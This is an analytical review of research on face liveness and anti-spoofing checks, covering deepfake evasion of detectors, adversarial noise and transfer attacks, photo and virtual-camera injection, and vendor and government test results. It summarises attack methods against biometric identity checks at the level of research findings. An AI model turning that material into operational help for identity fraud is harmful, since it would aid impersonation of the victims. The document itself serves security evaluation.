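Jiang and colleagues define the real half of the DeeperForensics test as the YouTube clips from FaceForensics++, so the DeeperForensics and FaceForensics++ tests should use the same real faces. Yet R50-OULU rejected 65.7% of the real faces in one test and 5.6% in the other. A new threshold would explain the difference, but different compression or a different choice of clips might too.

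If the thresholds did move, 91.7% is not the rate at which these fakes would get past a working system. When a score is uninformative, the threshold with the lowest ACER can fall almost anywhere, and the share of fakes accepted depends on where it falls. The ACER near 50% is the reliable finding.

That finding fits a detector that has learned to look for recapture traces, since neither the originals nor the swaps contained any.

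The swapped faces may still have had flaws in their texture. Jiang and colleagues trained XceptionNet, another convolutional network that works on single frames, on part of their standard set and tested it on the rest, which had different actors. It classified 100% of the undistorted test videos correctly, so there was some visible difference between real and fake videos that it could learn. We can't tell from the experiment whether that difference was in the skin, the lighting or the way the software blended the face into the frame. R50-OULU had no training that would have taught it to use that difference.

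### More fakes in the training data

Adding deepfakes to the training data worked well on familiar fakes but not on those in DeeperForensics. R50-OULU-FF, which was trained this way, accepted 1.9% of the fakes in FaceForensics++ and rejected 0.3% of the real faces. On DeeperForensics, it accepted 99.8% of the fakes and rejected no real faces, for an ACER of 49.9%.

The 99.8% also probably reflects a threshold chosen to minimise ACER. This network's scores separated real faces from fakes poorly. With a threshold that rejected 10% of the real faces, it still accepted 98.8% of the fakes, whereas random scores would have accepted 90%. In that range, the network tended to score the swapped faces as more live than the real ones, so accepting nearly everything gave the lowest ACER.

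The shared footage may have contributed. R50-OULU-FF was trained on YouTube clips with the marks of particular manipulation tools, labelled fake, and clips without those marks, labelled live. A DeeperForensics fake is a YouTube clip without those marks. The overlap also makes this an odd test of unfamiliar data. *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (2022) left DeeperForensics out of its own cross-dataset tests because the DeeperForensics fakes are built on the real videos of FaceForensics++.

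R50-FF and CADDM, the deepfake specialists, also did badly on DeeperForensics, with ACERs of 46.4% and 45.3%. SAFAS did best, at 30.6%, although it was trained only on prints and screens. Xu and colleagues group it with the failures, and its error rate is too high for a security check. But the rate is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that training on recaptured images can teach a network something useful about swapped faces. Xu and colleagues did not investigate which cue SAFAS used.

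Keeping two specialists and multiplying their scores did not solve the problem either. On FaceForensics++, R50-FF alone had an ACER of 1.8%, while the fused pair had 15.5%. A detector used outside its competence adds noise to the combined score. Suppose R50-FF correctly gives a real face 0.9 and a fake 0.2, but R50-OULU, whose scores are uninformative here, gives the real face 0.2 and the fake 0.95. The products are 0.18 and 0.19, so the fake ranks as more likely to be live. Later work on joint training has gone well beyond these two simple methods.

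### Compression, cameras and the quality of the skin

The gap between 31.3% and 91.7% may seem to reflect realism, with better fakes fooling both people and the network. Jiang and colleagues asked 100 people, most of them specialists in computer vision, to rate clips from seven collections. The raters judged 64.1% of the DeeperForensics clips to look real, the highest figure of the seven, and 8.4% of those from FaceForensics++, the lowest.

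That can't be the full explanation, because R50-OULU's acceptance of real faces rose just as steeply. The viewers were also watching video, and a clip can look fake because the face flickers or doesn't match the colour of the neck. Neither fault is much evidence about skin texture in a single frame.

The source of the footage also matters. R50-OULU learned to classify faces as live from OULU-NPU, whose videos come from the front cameras of six mobile devices. YouTube videos are shot with different cameras, lenses and lighting, and have already been compressed. Compression discards fine detail and can leave faint edges between the blocks the encoder works on. A real face on YouTube may therefore lack the skin grain of the training videos, or contain patterns that the network associates with a screen. Xu and colleagues used the "raw" version of FaceForensics++, but "raw" means only that the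 makers of the collection did not compress the clips again.

Compression also makes fakes harder to spot without improving the synthesised skin. Rössler and colleagues showed 143 people, mostly computer science students, a mixture of real and manipulated images. They classified 72% correctly at raw quality, 71% after light compression and 61% after heavy compression.

The 2024 study shows that detectors of prints and screens can miss nearly all face swaps. It does not show how their performance would change if the skin were more realistic, because it did not isolate texture. To do that, an experimenter would have to record real and swapped faces with the same camera, compress them identically, keep one threshold and vary only the quality of the synthesised skin.

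### Adversarial noise

Xu and colleagues next returned to the prints and screen replays in OULU-NPU, added computed noise to the images, and counted how many the detectors then accepted. The images still contained their recapture traces, so lifelike skin could not explain any extra acceptances.

The white-box test used projected gradient descent, with changes apparently limited to 8 brightness levels per pixel value. The black-box test used a simple query method. Such methods generally make small trial changes to the image and keep those that push the score towards "live".

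| Attack | CDCN: attacks accepted | SAFAS: attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| White-box, 1 step | 14.5% | 93.1% |
| White-box, 10 steps | 40.8% | 100.0% |
| Black-box, 1 query | 36.1% | 15.1% |
| Black-box, 10 queries | 45.6% | 16.9% |
| Black-box, 100 queries | 57.2% | 17.8% |
| Black-box, 1,000 queries | 62.3% | 22.9% |

A single gradient step was enough to make SAFAS fail, while CDCN resisted the attack much better, which Xu and colleagues credit to its central difference filters. In the black-box test, however, CDCN was more vulnerable, accepting 62.3% of the attacks after 1,000 queries, compared with 22.9% for SAFAS.

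On CDCN, a single black-box query did more damage than a single white-box step, and ten queries did more than ten steps. This is suspicious because an attacker who knows the weights can ignore them, so knowing them can't be a disadvantage. Either the query method was allowed larger changes (its limit is not given), or the gradient attack was a poor one for this network. A gradient can mislead an attacker if the network's output barely responds to tiny changes but shifts under larger ones. Either way, 40.8% is best read as a minimum, because a stronger white-box attack might do far better. The figure is therefore weak evidence that central differences protect a network.

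SAFAS's apparent strength against queries is also doubtful. The white-box test had already shown that changes of at most 8 levels can get at least 93% of the spoof images accepted. The query attack failed to find such a change in 1,000 attempts. If each query tests a change to one value in a 224 by 224 colour image, 1,000 queries cover less than 1% of the values, whereas a gradient step adjusts all of them at once. The size of the search protected SAFAS, but an attacker with another source of gradients can avoid that search.

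### Noise computed on a different network

That other source can be a substitute, or surrogate, network that the attacker runs on their own computer. Xu and colleagues used one detector to compute adversarial images, then submitted them to another.

The paper's text is inconsistent with its table. According to the text, images computed on SAFAS fooled CDCN, but the table lists the highest acceptance rate, 72.43%, for images computed on CDCN and tested on SAFAS.

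The table's column headings appear to be swapped, and the text is right. The attacker adds noise only to spoof images, so the share of live faces rejected (BPCER) depends entirely on the victim. The row with 72.43% has a BPCER of 6.39%, which is CDCN's figure elsewhere in the paper, compared with 6.94% for SAFAS and 1.39% for MDFAS. The other three rows fit the same pattern. With the headings corrected, the results are as follows.

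| Noise computed on | Submitted to | Attacks accepted | Accepted without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFAS | CDCN | 72.4% | 11.2% |
| SAFAS | MDFAS | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| CDCN | SAFAS | 16.5% | 15.1% |
| CDCN | MDFAS | 13.3% | 4.2% |

An attacker who had a copy of SAFAS but never queried CDCN did better against CDCN than one who queried it 1,000 times. Xu and colleagues conclude that noise transfers well from a strong surrogate to a weaker victim, but poorly from a weak surrogate to a stronger victim. CDCN had a lower ACER than SAFAS on OULU-NPU, so "strong" can't mean accurate on ordinary spoofs. The paper describes the success against stronger victims as limited, but MDFAS's acceptance rate more than tripled with either surrogate.

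They write that they used images from 100 steps of the query method, after which the surrogate accepted all of them. In the earlier test, though, 100 queries had got only 57.2% of the images past CDCN and 17.8% past SAFAS. They don't explain the difference, but they may have kept only the successful images or counted many queries as one step.

Four pairings are too few for a general rule. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested every ordered pair among 60 deepfake detectors, 3,540 pairs for each attack. Transfer was more common between detectors with the same underlying network or the same training data, but which similarity mattered most depended on the attack. A detector that was rarely fooled by attacks from one surrogate could still be vulnerable to attacks from another. The rates for deepfake detectors may not apply to anti-spoofing, but SAFAS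 likewise looks safe in the table above partly because CDCN was the only surrogate tried against it.

Keeping a detector's weights secret therefore offers less protection than the query results suggest. Many developers start with the same few public networks and training datasets, and this kind of similarity helped noise transfer between detectors.

### Unaltered photographs

In the last experiment, Xu and colleagues simulated an attacker who injects a genuine picture of the victim. They sent each live image to the detector twice and counted the first submission as a live person and the second as an attack.

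| Detector | Live faces rejected | "Attacks" accepted | ACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDCN | 6.39% | 93.61% | 50.00% |
| SAFAS | 6.94% | 93.06% | 50.00% |
| MDFAS | 1.39% | 98.91% | 50.00% |

They describe these error rates as alarming. But the rates follow from the design of the experiment, and nobody needed to run a detector twice to get them. Each of these detectors computes its score from the image alone, so the same image always gets the same score. Let A be the share of the live images that it accepts. Then:

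BPCER = 1 − A on the first submission

APCER = A on the second submission

ACER = (1 − A + A) / 2 = 50%

CDCN rejects 6.39% of the images the first time, so it must accept the other 93.61% the second time. The 98.91% printed for MDFAS looks like a misprint for 98.61%, since 98.91% would not give an ACER of 50.00%.

The same holds at any threshold. The AUC is also exactly 0.5 if a tie counts as half a correct ranking. Each image ties with its own copy, and any two images with different scores are compared twice, once with each labeled as the attack, so one comparison is right and the other is wrong.

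This test therefore makes better detectors look worse. R50-OULU rejected none of the live faces in OULU-NPU, so it would have accepted 100% of the attacks here. The rates of 93% to 99% aren't a sound basis for comparing detectors, and they don't measure the same kind of weakness as the deepfake results.

No detector that receives only the image can distinguish a picture of a customer taken a moment ago from the same picture injected later, because the two inputs are identical. More training data or a larger network can't change that. The injected picture is the extreme case of realistic texture, since it shows real skin recorded by a phone camera. Texture fully explains the failure here because the image has no flaw for a detector to find.

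A perfect deepfake would produce the same pattern. If swapped faces had the same distribution of scores as real ones, the share of fakes accepted and the share of real faces rejected would add up to 100%. For R50-OULU they added up to 97.3% on DeeperForensics and 97.0% on FaceForensics++. The sum alone doesn't show whether the fakes are perfect or the detector relies on the wrong features. XceptionNet's success on DeeperForensics makes the second explanation much more likely for that dataset.

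The experiment provides little evidence of how often a photograph taken from social media would fool a detector. Such a picture may have been beauty-filtered, compressed several times, or taken at a party. A detector trained on phone videos might reject it because it looks unlike them, even though the face is genuine. A secret recording of the victim's face on a similar phone would be much closer to the case the experiment simulated.

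A system that stored earlier submissions could also refuse exact copies of them. Xu and colleagues point out that single-image detectors keep no such record. An attacker could still evade this check by cropping the picture slightly or using a picture the bank had never received.

### Checking more than the picture

Xu and colleagues see the basic problem with single-image detectors as that they look only for artefacts and can't establish that a person is physically near the camera and using the device. The group would limit such detectors to low-value transactions on hardware that the operator controls, such as a public kiosk under surveillance.

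They recommend training on as many devices, people and attack types as possible, but argue that this will never be enough. Nobody can collect examples from every possible generator, and compression or other processing can change the artefacts that a detector has learned. R50-OULU-FF's results are consistent with both points, although they come from one network and one unfamiliar collection.

For stolen photographs, they think the best solution is for the camera hardware to sign each image cryptographically and for the hardware's manufacturer to verify that the image is authentic. Phone makers, operating-system developers and anti-spoofing companies would need to cooperate on this, which they had not yet done in 2024. The timing tests of Kurmankhojayev and colleagues are another attempt to get evidence from the camera, but without a signature.

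Xu and colleagues also propose proactive anti-spoofing. A server picks a random signal, the device projects it onto the scene as visible or infrared light, and the server checks that the recorded face reflects it. A photograph taken earlier would not contain that signal. They rate this approach as more secure than the alternatives, but the ratings are their own judgement and they ran no experiment on it. The paper's evidence for the problem is therefore much stronger than its evidence for this solution.

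The detectors belong to an earlier generation. Researchers have since moved towards large, general-purpose vision models, and *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) compares many of these on data from unfamiliar collections. These models may well do better than the 2024 detectors on prints, screens and face swaps. The face swaps in the study were also old, from collections published in 2019 and 2020. Xu and colleagues believed their findings would hold for newer generators such as Stable Diffusion, but they did not test any.

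## Deepfakes against commercial liveness checks

Many apps send the user's selfie or video to a cloud service instead of running their own anti-spoofing network. The service may combine a liveness check with a deepfake detector and a face matcher. In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) present what they call the first systematic study of the security of such services in real-world settings. Their test system, LiveBugger, generated deepfakes, submitted them to the services and recorded which parts of each service accepted them.

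### Six vendors and four kinds of check

The study centred on six large Chinese vendors, whose names Li and colleagues replaced with codes such as BD and TC. Between them, the vendors sold four kinds of check:

- An image check receives one photograph.
- A silent-video check receives a short clip and asks nothing of the user.
- A voice check asks the user to read out random digits.
- An action check asks for movements such as blinking or turning the head.

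LiveBugger simulated an attacker who has a single photograph of the victim and no inside knowledge of the service. It used six deepfake methods, two for face swapping and four for face reenactment. The most successful were FaceShifter, a face-swapping method, and FOMM, a reenactment method. LiveBugger sent the files directly to the services, so the fakes were never printed or shown on a screen.

Li and colleagues reported four rates. The liveness evasion rate is the share of files that pass the liveness stage, including any required words or movements. The anti-deepfake evasion rate is the share that pass the deepfake detector, which only BD and TC had. The face matching rate is the share that the matcher accepts as the victim. The overall evasion rate counts only files that pass every stage, so for fakes it amounts to the APCER of the whole service.

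They also measured these rates on genuine images and videos, where a higher rate is better because it means more real customers get through. BD's image check, for instance, passed 75% of 200 genuine images at the liveness stage, 90% at the deepfake detector and 99% at the matcher. 68% passed all three stages, so BD turned away about a third of the genuine images.

### Face swaps that passed more often than genuine photographs

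At two vendors, the image check accepted face swaps more readily than genuine photographs.

| Vendor | Genuine images accepted | Face swaps accepted, best method |
|---|---|---|
| BD | 68% | 78% |
| TC | 42% | 56% |
| CW | 97% | over 95% |
| iFT | 99% | over 95% |

Taken at face value, BD's figures give an ACER of (32 + 78) / 2 = 55% and TC's give 57%, both worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

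But the two columns aren't directly comparable. The genuine images were a random sample from CelebA-Spoof, and Li and colleagues think that many failed because of lighting or pose. The swaps used pictures of other people that the same service had already accepted, so each fake had acceptable lighting and pose. The baseline acceptance rate for the fakes is therefore close to 100%, and inserting a synthetic face lowered it to 78% at BD and 56% at TC. These two checks reacted to the swap, or to something that came with it, but they reacted even more to ordinary properties of a photograph that are unrelated to whether the face is real.

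The deepfake detectors added almost no protection here. BD's passed 94% of FaceShifter's images and 90% of genuine ones, while TC's passed 99% and 85%, respectively.

TC rejected the most genuine images of these vendors and also the most fakes. Li and colleagues suspect that this reflects the usual trade-off in choosing a threshold. They used each vendor's recommended settings.

### Silent, spoken and acted videos

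For the silent-video checks, Li and colleagues combined 40 photographs of victims with five videos of other people. Every vendor accepted more than 40% of the fakes from at least one method, and CW accepted more than 90%. CW also accepted 97% of genuine videos, so it let nearly everything through, much as the ResNet-50 trained on OULU-NPU did with the DeeperForensics clips. BD accepted only 25% of genuine videos, a lower rate than for the best fakes.

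Asking users to say random digits added little security. BD accepted more than 60% of FaceShifter's fakes in its voice check, a higher share than in its silent check. BD advertised a lip-reading feature, but Li and colleagues found no sign that the feature worked. CW did compare lip movements with the digits and rejected every fake that didn't match, but it accepted about 60% of FOMM's fakes that did. Li and colleagues tested longer strings of digits at three vendors, and the extra length made no difference at any of them.

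Action checks were no stronger. HW's liveness stage passed up to 97% of fakes, and up to 80% passed the whole service. The overall figure stayed near 80% whether HW asked for one movement or four. Each vendor chose from a short list of movements, such as blinking, opening the mouth and turning the head, which a reenactment method can reproduce. A later section covers a 2026 experiment with random gestures, which are less predictable. Large movements visibly distorted the synthetic faces, but the services didn't reject those faces more often. None of the six checked whether consecutive frames followed on from one another.

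### Replays, deepfakes and genuine videos

The same study also tested BD and TC with ordinary presentation attacks. The table shows the share of clips that each stage of their silent-video checks accepted. It combines separate experiments on different clips, so small differences mean little.

| Clips | BD: liveness | BD: deepfake detector | TC: liveness | TC: deepfake detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
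| Genuine videos | 67% | 37% | 72% | 100% |
| Replays | 4.9% | 100% | 2.5% | 19% |
| FOMM deepfakes | 95% | 33% | 29% | 59% |

The results for BD's liveness stage fit the recapture explanation very well. It rejected almost every replay and accepted almost every deepfake, as expected of a detector that looks for traces of screens and paper. It accepted genuine videos less often than deepfakes, perhaps because some genuine videos were badly lit or filmed at an awkward distance.

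TC's liveness stage fits this pattern less well. It rejected 71% of the FOMM fakes, although they carried no recapture traces, and accepted most genuine videos. It may have been responding to skin texture or, equally, to stiff movement, because FOMM animates a still photograph. Li and colleagues also found that the liveness stage accepted 32% of the FOMM fakes made from photographs that had passed TC's image check, but only 5% of those made from photographs that had failed it. This suggests that the liveness stage shared some of the image check's sensitivity to lighting and pose.

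The deepfake detectors had evidently learned to detect something other than deepfakes. TC's detector rejected 81% of replays, so it was also responding to recapture. BD's detector accepted every replay but only 37% of genuine videos and 33% of FOMM's fakes, which makes it nearly useless against FOMM. However, it rejected every fake from ICface, a weaker method, after almost all of them had passed the liveness stage.

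### Invisible realism and visible quality

Li and colleagues suspected that FaceShifter passed deepfake detectors more easily than FOMM because its training used a discriminator, the second network in a GAN. They compared versions of FOMM trained with and without a discriminator, since FOMM works either way but FaceShifter didn't produce usable faces without one.

| Vendor and stage | FOMM without discriminator | FOMM with discriminator | P-value |
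|---|---|---|---|
| BD, deepfake detector | 33% | 46% | 0.00000039 |
| TC, deepfake detector | 59% | 69% | 0.042 |
| BD, liveness | 95% | 97% | 0.14 |
| TC, liveness | 29% | 36% | 0.29 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the discriminator had no effect. Li and colleagues saw no difference between the two sets of videos. BD's detector must therefore have relied partly on patterns too subtle for people to notice, and the discriminator had trained the generator to remove some of them.

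This is the study's best evidence that realistic texture helps a deepfake to pass, though it doesn't isolate texture. A discriminator penalises any difference it can find between real and synthetic images, including differences in colour, sharpness or how the face joins the background. In a later comparison in the same study, with different photographs, adding the discriminator raised acceptance by BD's detector from 22% to 39%, but acceptance by TC's stayed at 52%.

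The liveness stages changed less, and neither gap was statistically significant. BD's already accepted 95% of the fakes, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise, but TC's had plenty. A small change is expected from a liveness stage that mainly checks for recapture, because neither version of FOMM adds recapture traces.

Li and colleagues report that some poor-looking fakes passed a deepfake detector that caught better-looking ones. They show frames from a low-quality video that passed and a high-quality one that failed. They also treat how often a method's videos match the victim's face as a sign of quality, and note that FOMM's videos matched more often than FaceShifter's but passed the detector less often.

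That last step is doubtful, because a blurred or smeared picture can still be a good likeness. FaceShifter's discriminator could also explain the difference between the methods, as Li and colleagues suggest. The frames are only a couple of examples. The action checks are somewhat better evidence, because fakes with large movements looked bad to people, yet TC's detector passed up to 100% of those made by FaceShifter.

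The two findings are compatible if visible quality and fine statistics are separate. Blur can make a face look worse while removing the faint pattern that a detector depends on. Shrinking and compressing images weakened Liu, Qi and Torr's GAN-face detector in this way. The same loss of detail might explain why BD's deepfake detector accepted every replay, since recapture blurs the image. But Li and colleagues didn't test this, and TC's detector behaved in the opposite way.

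The vendors did not disclose their models, and Li and colleagues saw only the results the services returned, which don't reveal what kind of model each vendor used. An image check has only the pixels of one picture to work with, so it could plausibly use a convolutional network trained on texture, but this is an inference. A video check could also rely on motion. BD's liveness stage resembles the open detectors in what it rejects, but very different networks could reject similar inputs.

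### Other vendors, finished apps and a tax fraud

Li and colleagues also tried three services from outside China. A German vendor accepted 84% of fakes in its silent-video check and 82% in its check that required movements. A French image check accepted 90%, and a Korean one accepted 52%. The German vendor had passed level A and B tests under the ISO/IEC standard for presentation attacks, but that standard doesn't cover injection.

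The results for four demonstration apps are coarser, because Li and colleagues tried five identities on each and counted the attack as successful if more than three got through. The attack succeeded against three of the apps. The fourth, which checked for continuity between frames, did not accept the fakes, although its confidence that they were attacks fell from 0.99 to about 0.5 in one version of the test.

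The researchers then tested four finished apps, for an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city's citizen card, using the accounts of only five consenting volunteers. All four apps accepted the fakes, but the researchers didn't report an acceptance rate. Each app had between 15 million and 330 million users or downloads.

Li and colleagues compared 100 genuine videos from each of several groups and found that TC's liveness stage had an "evasion rate" of 78% for women and 46% for men. They warn that attackers could use this difference to choose victims. But because the videos were genuine, the result directly shows that TC rejected more than half of the real men. BD's liveness stage had a smaller gap, with 96% for women and 74% for men. Both vendors also rejected people of colour more often than white people at this stage. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with deepfakes.

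Li and colleagues cite a report that a group in China had already used deepfake software to defeat a government-run face check and issue fake tax invoices worth $76.2 million. As in the ABN AMRO case, the account doesn't establish which cues the check relied on.

The study is now four years old, and its figures reflect the services and deepfakes of around 2021. Both have had time to improve since then. Li and colleagues told the vendors about their results, and one vendor announced that it had started work on deepfake detection.

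### US government tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two larger independent tests of commercial liveness checks at a facility in Maryland. They included active systems, which test the whole process with a live user, and passive systems, which score images collected beforehand. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes the earlier test, which covered six active and 15 passive systems and had 660 participants and more than 1,200 presentation attacks.

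Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. On prints and screens, the median system had an error rate of 2% and the worst had 88%. The active systems accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users, with a median of 85%. The median passive system accepted all of them, while the worst accepted 62%. Active systems had an error rate of 20% for people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% for younger adults.

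DHS followed this with the Remote Identity Validation Rally, or RIVR, and vendors announced their results in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, six active and 12 passive systems took part. Eight of the passive systems met the minimum standard for accepting genuine users, but only one met the minimum for stopping attacks.

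| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | passive | 1.7% | below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security | active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| "PAD-A 2" | active | 0% | about 6% | not given |

DHS doesn't name the vendors in its results, so the companies identified themselves in announcements that can be hard to reconcile. Paravision (2026) claims that its system outperformed the best active one in security and user experience. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a press release, claims that Identy.io's active system was the only one to stop every attack. Paravision is presumably comparing itself with Idemia's system, which met every minimum standard. If Identy.io's claim is right, its product is PAD-A 2, which exceeded the 5% limit for rejecting genuine users by about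 one percentage point.

A vendor can also choose which attacks to mention. DHS divides attacks into three classes, which the vendor Facephi describes as prints and screen images (A), paper masks and video replays (B), and sophisticated attacks with specialised equipment (C). Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports the company Aware's claim that its passive system blocked all class C attacks. But Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the overall standard for attacks. If both statements are correct, Aware's system must have missed the standard by accepting too many of the simpler attacks in classes A and B.

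These tests have an advantage over LiveBugger because they use people and ordinary smartphones. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* notes that this introduces differences in lighting and between makers' cameras. However, the tests provide little evidence about injected deepfakes. A system can have a low error rate on RIVR's attacks and a high one on clean digital fakes, as BD's liveness stage did.

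DHS appears to recognise the gap. In a separate request for software to protect live video from injection, it required bidders to offer something different from existing liveness detection (Biometric Update, *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*). In September 2026, it extended RIVR to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The March figures predate that change.

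The Center for Identification Technology Research organised an image benchmark of passive checks with Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Jadhav (2026) reported in *Mitek’s passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* that Mitek did well. An image benchmark is closer to the academic experiments than RIVR's active test is, because the software has only a picture to judge. Whether a good score extends to deepfakes depends on which fakes the organisers included.

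### Laboratory tests of injection detection

Independent laboratories have begun to test injection detection separately. Burt (2026) reports in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that Idemia Public Security's product blocked every injection attack when the laboratory BixeLab tested it in October 2026. Burt presents this as confirmed compliance with a standard. The standard is probably CEN's 2024 specification, which the laboratory iBeta also tests against.

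The strength of a perfect score depends on the number of attempts. Suppose the true chance that an attack succeeds is p, and attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A laboratory that saw no successes in 100 attempts could therefore rule out only success rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 attempts, the limit would be about 0.3%. The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, so it doesn't cover a criminal who uses a new generator or a new way of replacing the camera's output.

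A certificate may also not show how often a product rejects genuine users. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* makes this point about iBeta's older tests of presentation attacks. To pass, a product must accept no attacks, but it is often allowed to reject up to 15% of genuine users, and iBeta's public list shows only that the product passed. Paravision had just done well in RIVR and has a commercial reason to prefer a test that publishes error rates, but its criticism is sound given the trade-off between APCER and BPCER.

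An injection test of a whole product can't show whether its image analysis has improved. The product might have rejected a deepfake because of its skin texture, because the app detected tampering, or because the camera behaved unusually. The reason may not matter to a bank, but it matters a great deal when assessing texture analysis, since a product could block every injected fake while its image network remained as easy to fool as before.

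### How well virtual-camera detection works

The timing tests described earlier can detect an injection without analyzing the face. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues reported an AUC above 0.9 for their classifiers, but the error rates at fixed thresholds were much less encouraging.

| Virtual cameras accepted (APCER) | Genuine sessions rejected (BPCER) | ACER |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| 1% | 68.3% | 34.7% |
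| 0.1% | 91.7% | 45.9% |

If 100 of 10,000 applicants used a virtual camera, the classifier at the most lenient setting in the table would flag 90 of them, along with about 1,445 of the 9,900 genuine applicants. Roughly 94% of the people flagged would therefore be genuine. For this reason, Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend a lenient setting, with other checks to catch what gets through. They add that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results.

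The test set is too small to measure an APCER of 0.1%, the rate in the strictest row. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues kept 20% of their data for testing, which comes to about 562 attacks, and 0.1% of that is about half an attack. In practice, the row describes a threshold that stops all or nearly all of the attacks in this sample.

The mix of devices could also have made attacks easier to detect. The collection has 225 attacks and only nine genuine sessions from Linux computers, but 1,066 attacks and 23,069 genuine sessions from Android. Ranking sessions only by their operating system's share of attacks would give an AUC of about 0.75 on the full collection. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues trained only on camera measurements, but these vary with the operating system and browser, so a model could partly infer the platform from them. Like screen edges in anti-spoofing data, the platform would be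 a shortcut, and it could fail if attackers moved to more common devices. The operating system alone can't explain the whole result, because the classifiers scored well above 0.75.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues' method also covers only software that imitates a camera. They did not test attacks that overwrite the video later, which they leave to other security measures. The figures are a vendor's own, but they are still useful because they are unflattering.

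### Android tools and banking apps in 2026

Injection is no longer confined to desktop computers. In August, Okunytė reported that researchers at the news site Cybernews had found an Android toolkit that makes fake photos and videos appear as a live camera feed during identity checks (*Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks*, 2026). The report is evidence that such tools exist, but not of how often they work or how many people use them. It makes the Android figures important for virtual-camera detection, because most of the genuine sessions that Kurmankhojayev and colleagues collected came from Android, where each false alarm affects a real customer.

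In November, the security researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo released the results of eight months' work on eight banking and financial apps and five biometric development kits, which are ready-made components for building apps. They demonstrated at least one bypass for every product, according to Laskov (2026), in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it*. This result counts vulnerable products, so it can't be compared with an APCER, which counts successful attempts. A bypass of an Android app may also exploit the software around the camera instead of causing a mistake about the face, in which case even a network that classified skin texture perfectly would not have helped.

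## Adversarial images that survive being shown on a screen

An attacker who can replace the camera's output has little use for adversarial noise, because an ordinary photograph of the victim has no recapture traces and may pass unaltered. Noise makes more sense for an attacker who has to hold a screen up to a real camera and expects the screen to be detected. In their noise experiment, Xu and colleagues fed the altered images straight into the detectors instead of showing them to a camera on a screen.

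In *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019) computed noise for photographs of a screen, displayed the altered photographs on a monitor and photographed them with a phone. The abstract of the journal version, *Adversarial examples for replay attacks against CNN-based face recognition with anti-spoofing capability* (2020), presents the attack as an alternative to making replayed faces more realistic. The experiment is therefore a useful test of the texture explanation, since every image that passed had been through a screen and a camera twice.

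### The double-recapture problem

Researchers had already made adversarial objects that work in front of a camera, such as printed spectacle frames that fool a face matcher. Printing and photographing such an object can weaken the perturbation. Anti-spoofing adds another obstacle because the detector, unlike a face matcher, looks for the changes that printing or display causes. Even if the noise removed every recapture trace from the image file, displaying the file would add new ones. The altered pixel row that passed the toy detector earlier would probably gain new peaks and dips on a second screen.

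The attacker also has to choose a starting image. According to Zhang and colleagues, the victim's original photograph is a poor choice because the detector already classifies it as live and it contains no recapture traces to work on. The image that the target's camera records of the screen would be better, but the attacker has no access to it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker owns the same model of phone as the target. The attacker displays the victim's photograph, photographs the screen and computes noise to add to the resulting picture. The target's phone then photographs the altered picture on a second display. The noise has to cancel the traces left by the first recapture and compensate in advance for those the second will add. It must also keep working when the second camera is slightly tilted or records different colours.

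### A detector trained in the same room

Zhang and colleagues assembled a complete authentication system as the target. It detected a face, matched it to an enrolled person and then checked whether it was live. Anti-spoofing usually comes before matching, but this order let the spoofing detector classify the cropped face alone. It also meant that the attacker had to confine the noise to the face, where it could interfere with matching.

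Zhang and colleagues used an open-source library to detect and match faces, and it identified everyone in the test set correctly when there was no attack. The anti-spoofing network was VGG-16, an older convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They retrained some of its layers on about 30,000 spoof images and about 13,000 frames from genuine videos in REPLAY-MOBILE, a public collection. They made the spoofs by playing the same videos on a monitor and photographing the screen from various angles and distances with a Samsung Note9 phone.

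The network classified 93.17% of the test images correctly. Labeling every image a spoof would have scored about 70%, if the test images had the same proportion of spoofs as the whole collection. The detector was reasonable but not outstanding, especially since the test images came from the same monitor, phone and room as the training images.

The live images came from the original video files, while every spoof image had been captured with the Samsung phone. The network could therefore have learned to treat the phone's processing, as well as traces from the monitor, as a sign of a spoof. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the system with live people in front of the phone, so the experiment can't show whether the network would have accepted them. It also can't show exactly which traces the noise had to overcome.

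### Averaging the loss over many distortions

An ordinary adversarial attack finds noise that works on one exact image file. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed finding noise that works on average over a range of distortions, a method called expectation over transformation. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to recapture. In the notation used earlier, with s for the attacker's own photograph of the screen, their objective is:

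minimise E[L(f(r(s + δ)), "live")] + λ‖δ‖ over δ, with r drawn at random from R

As before, δ is the noise, f is the network and L is the loss. R is a set of distortions that might occur during recapture, r is one random combination of them, and E is the average over those combinations. The last term penalises large noise, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the noise and λ is the weight of the penalty.

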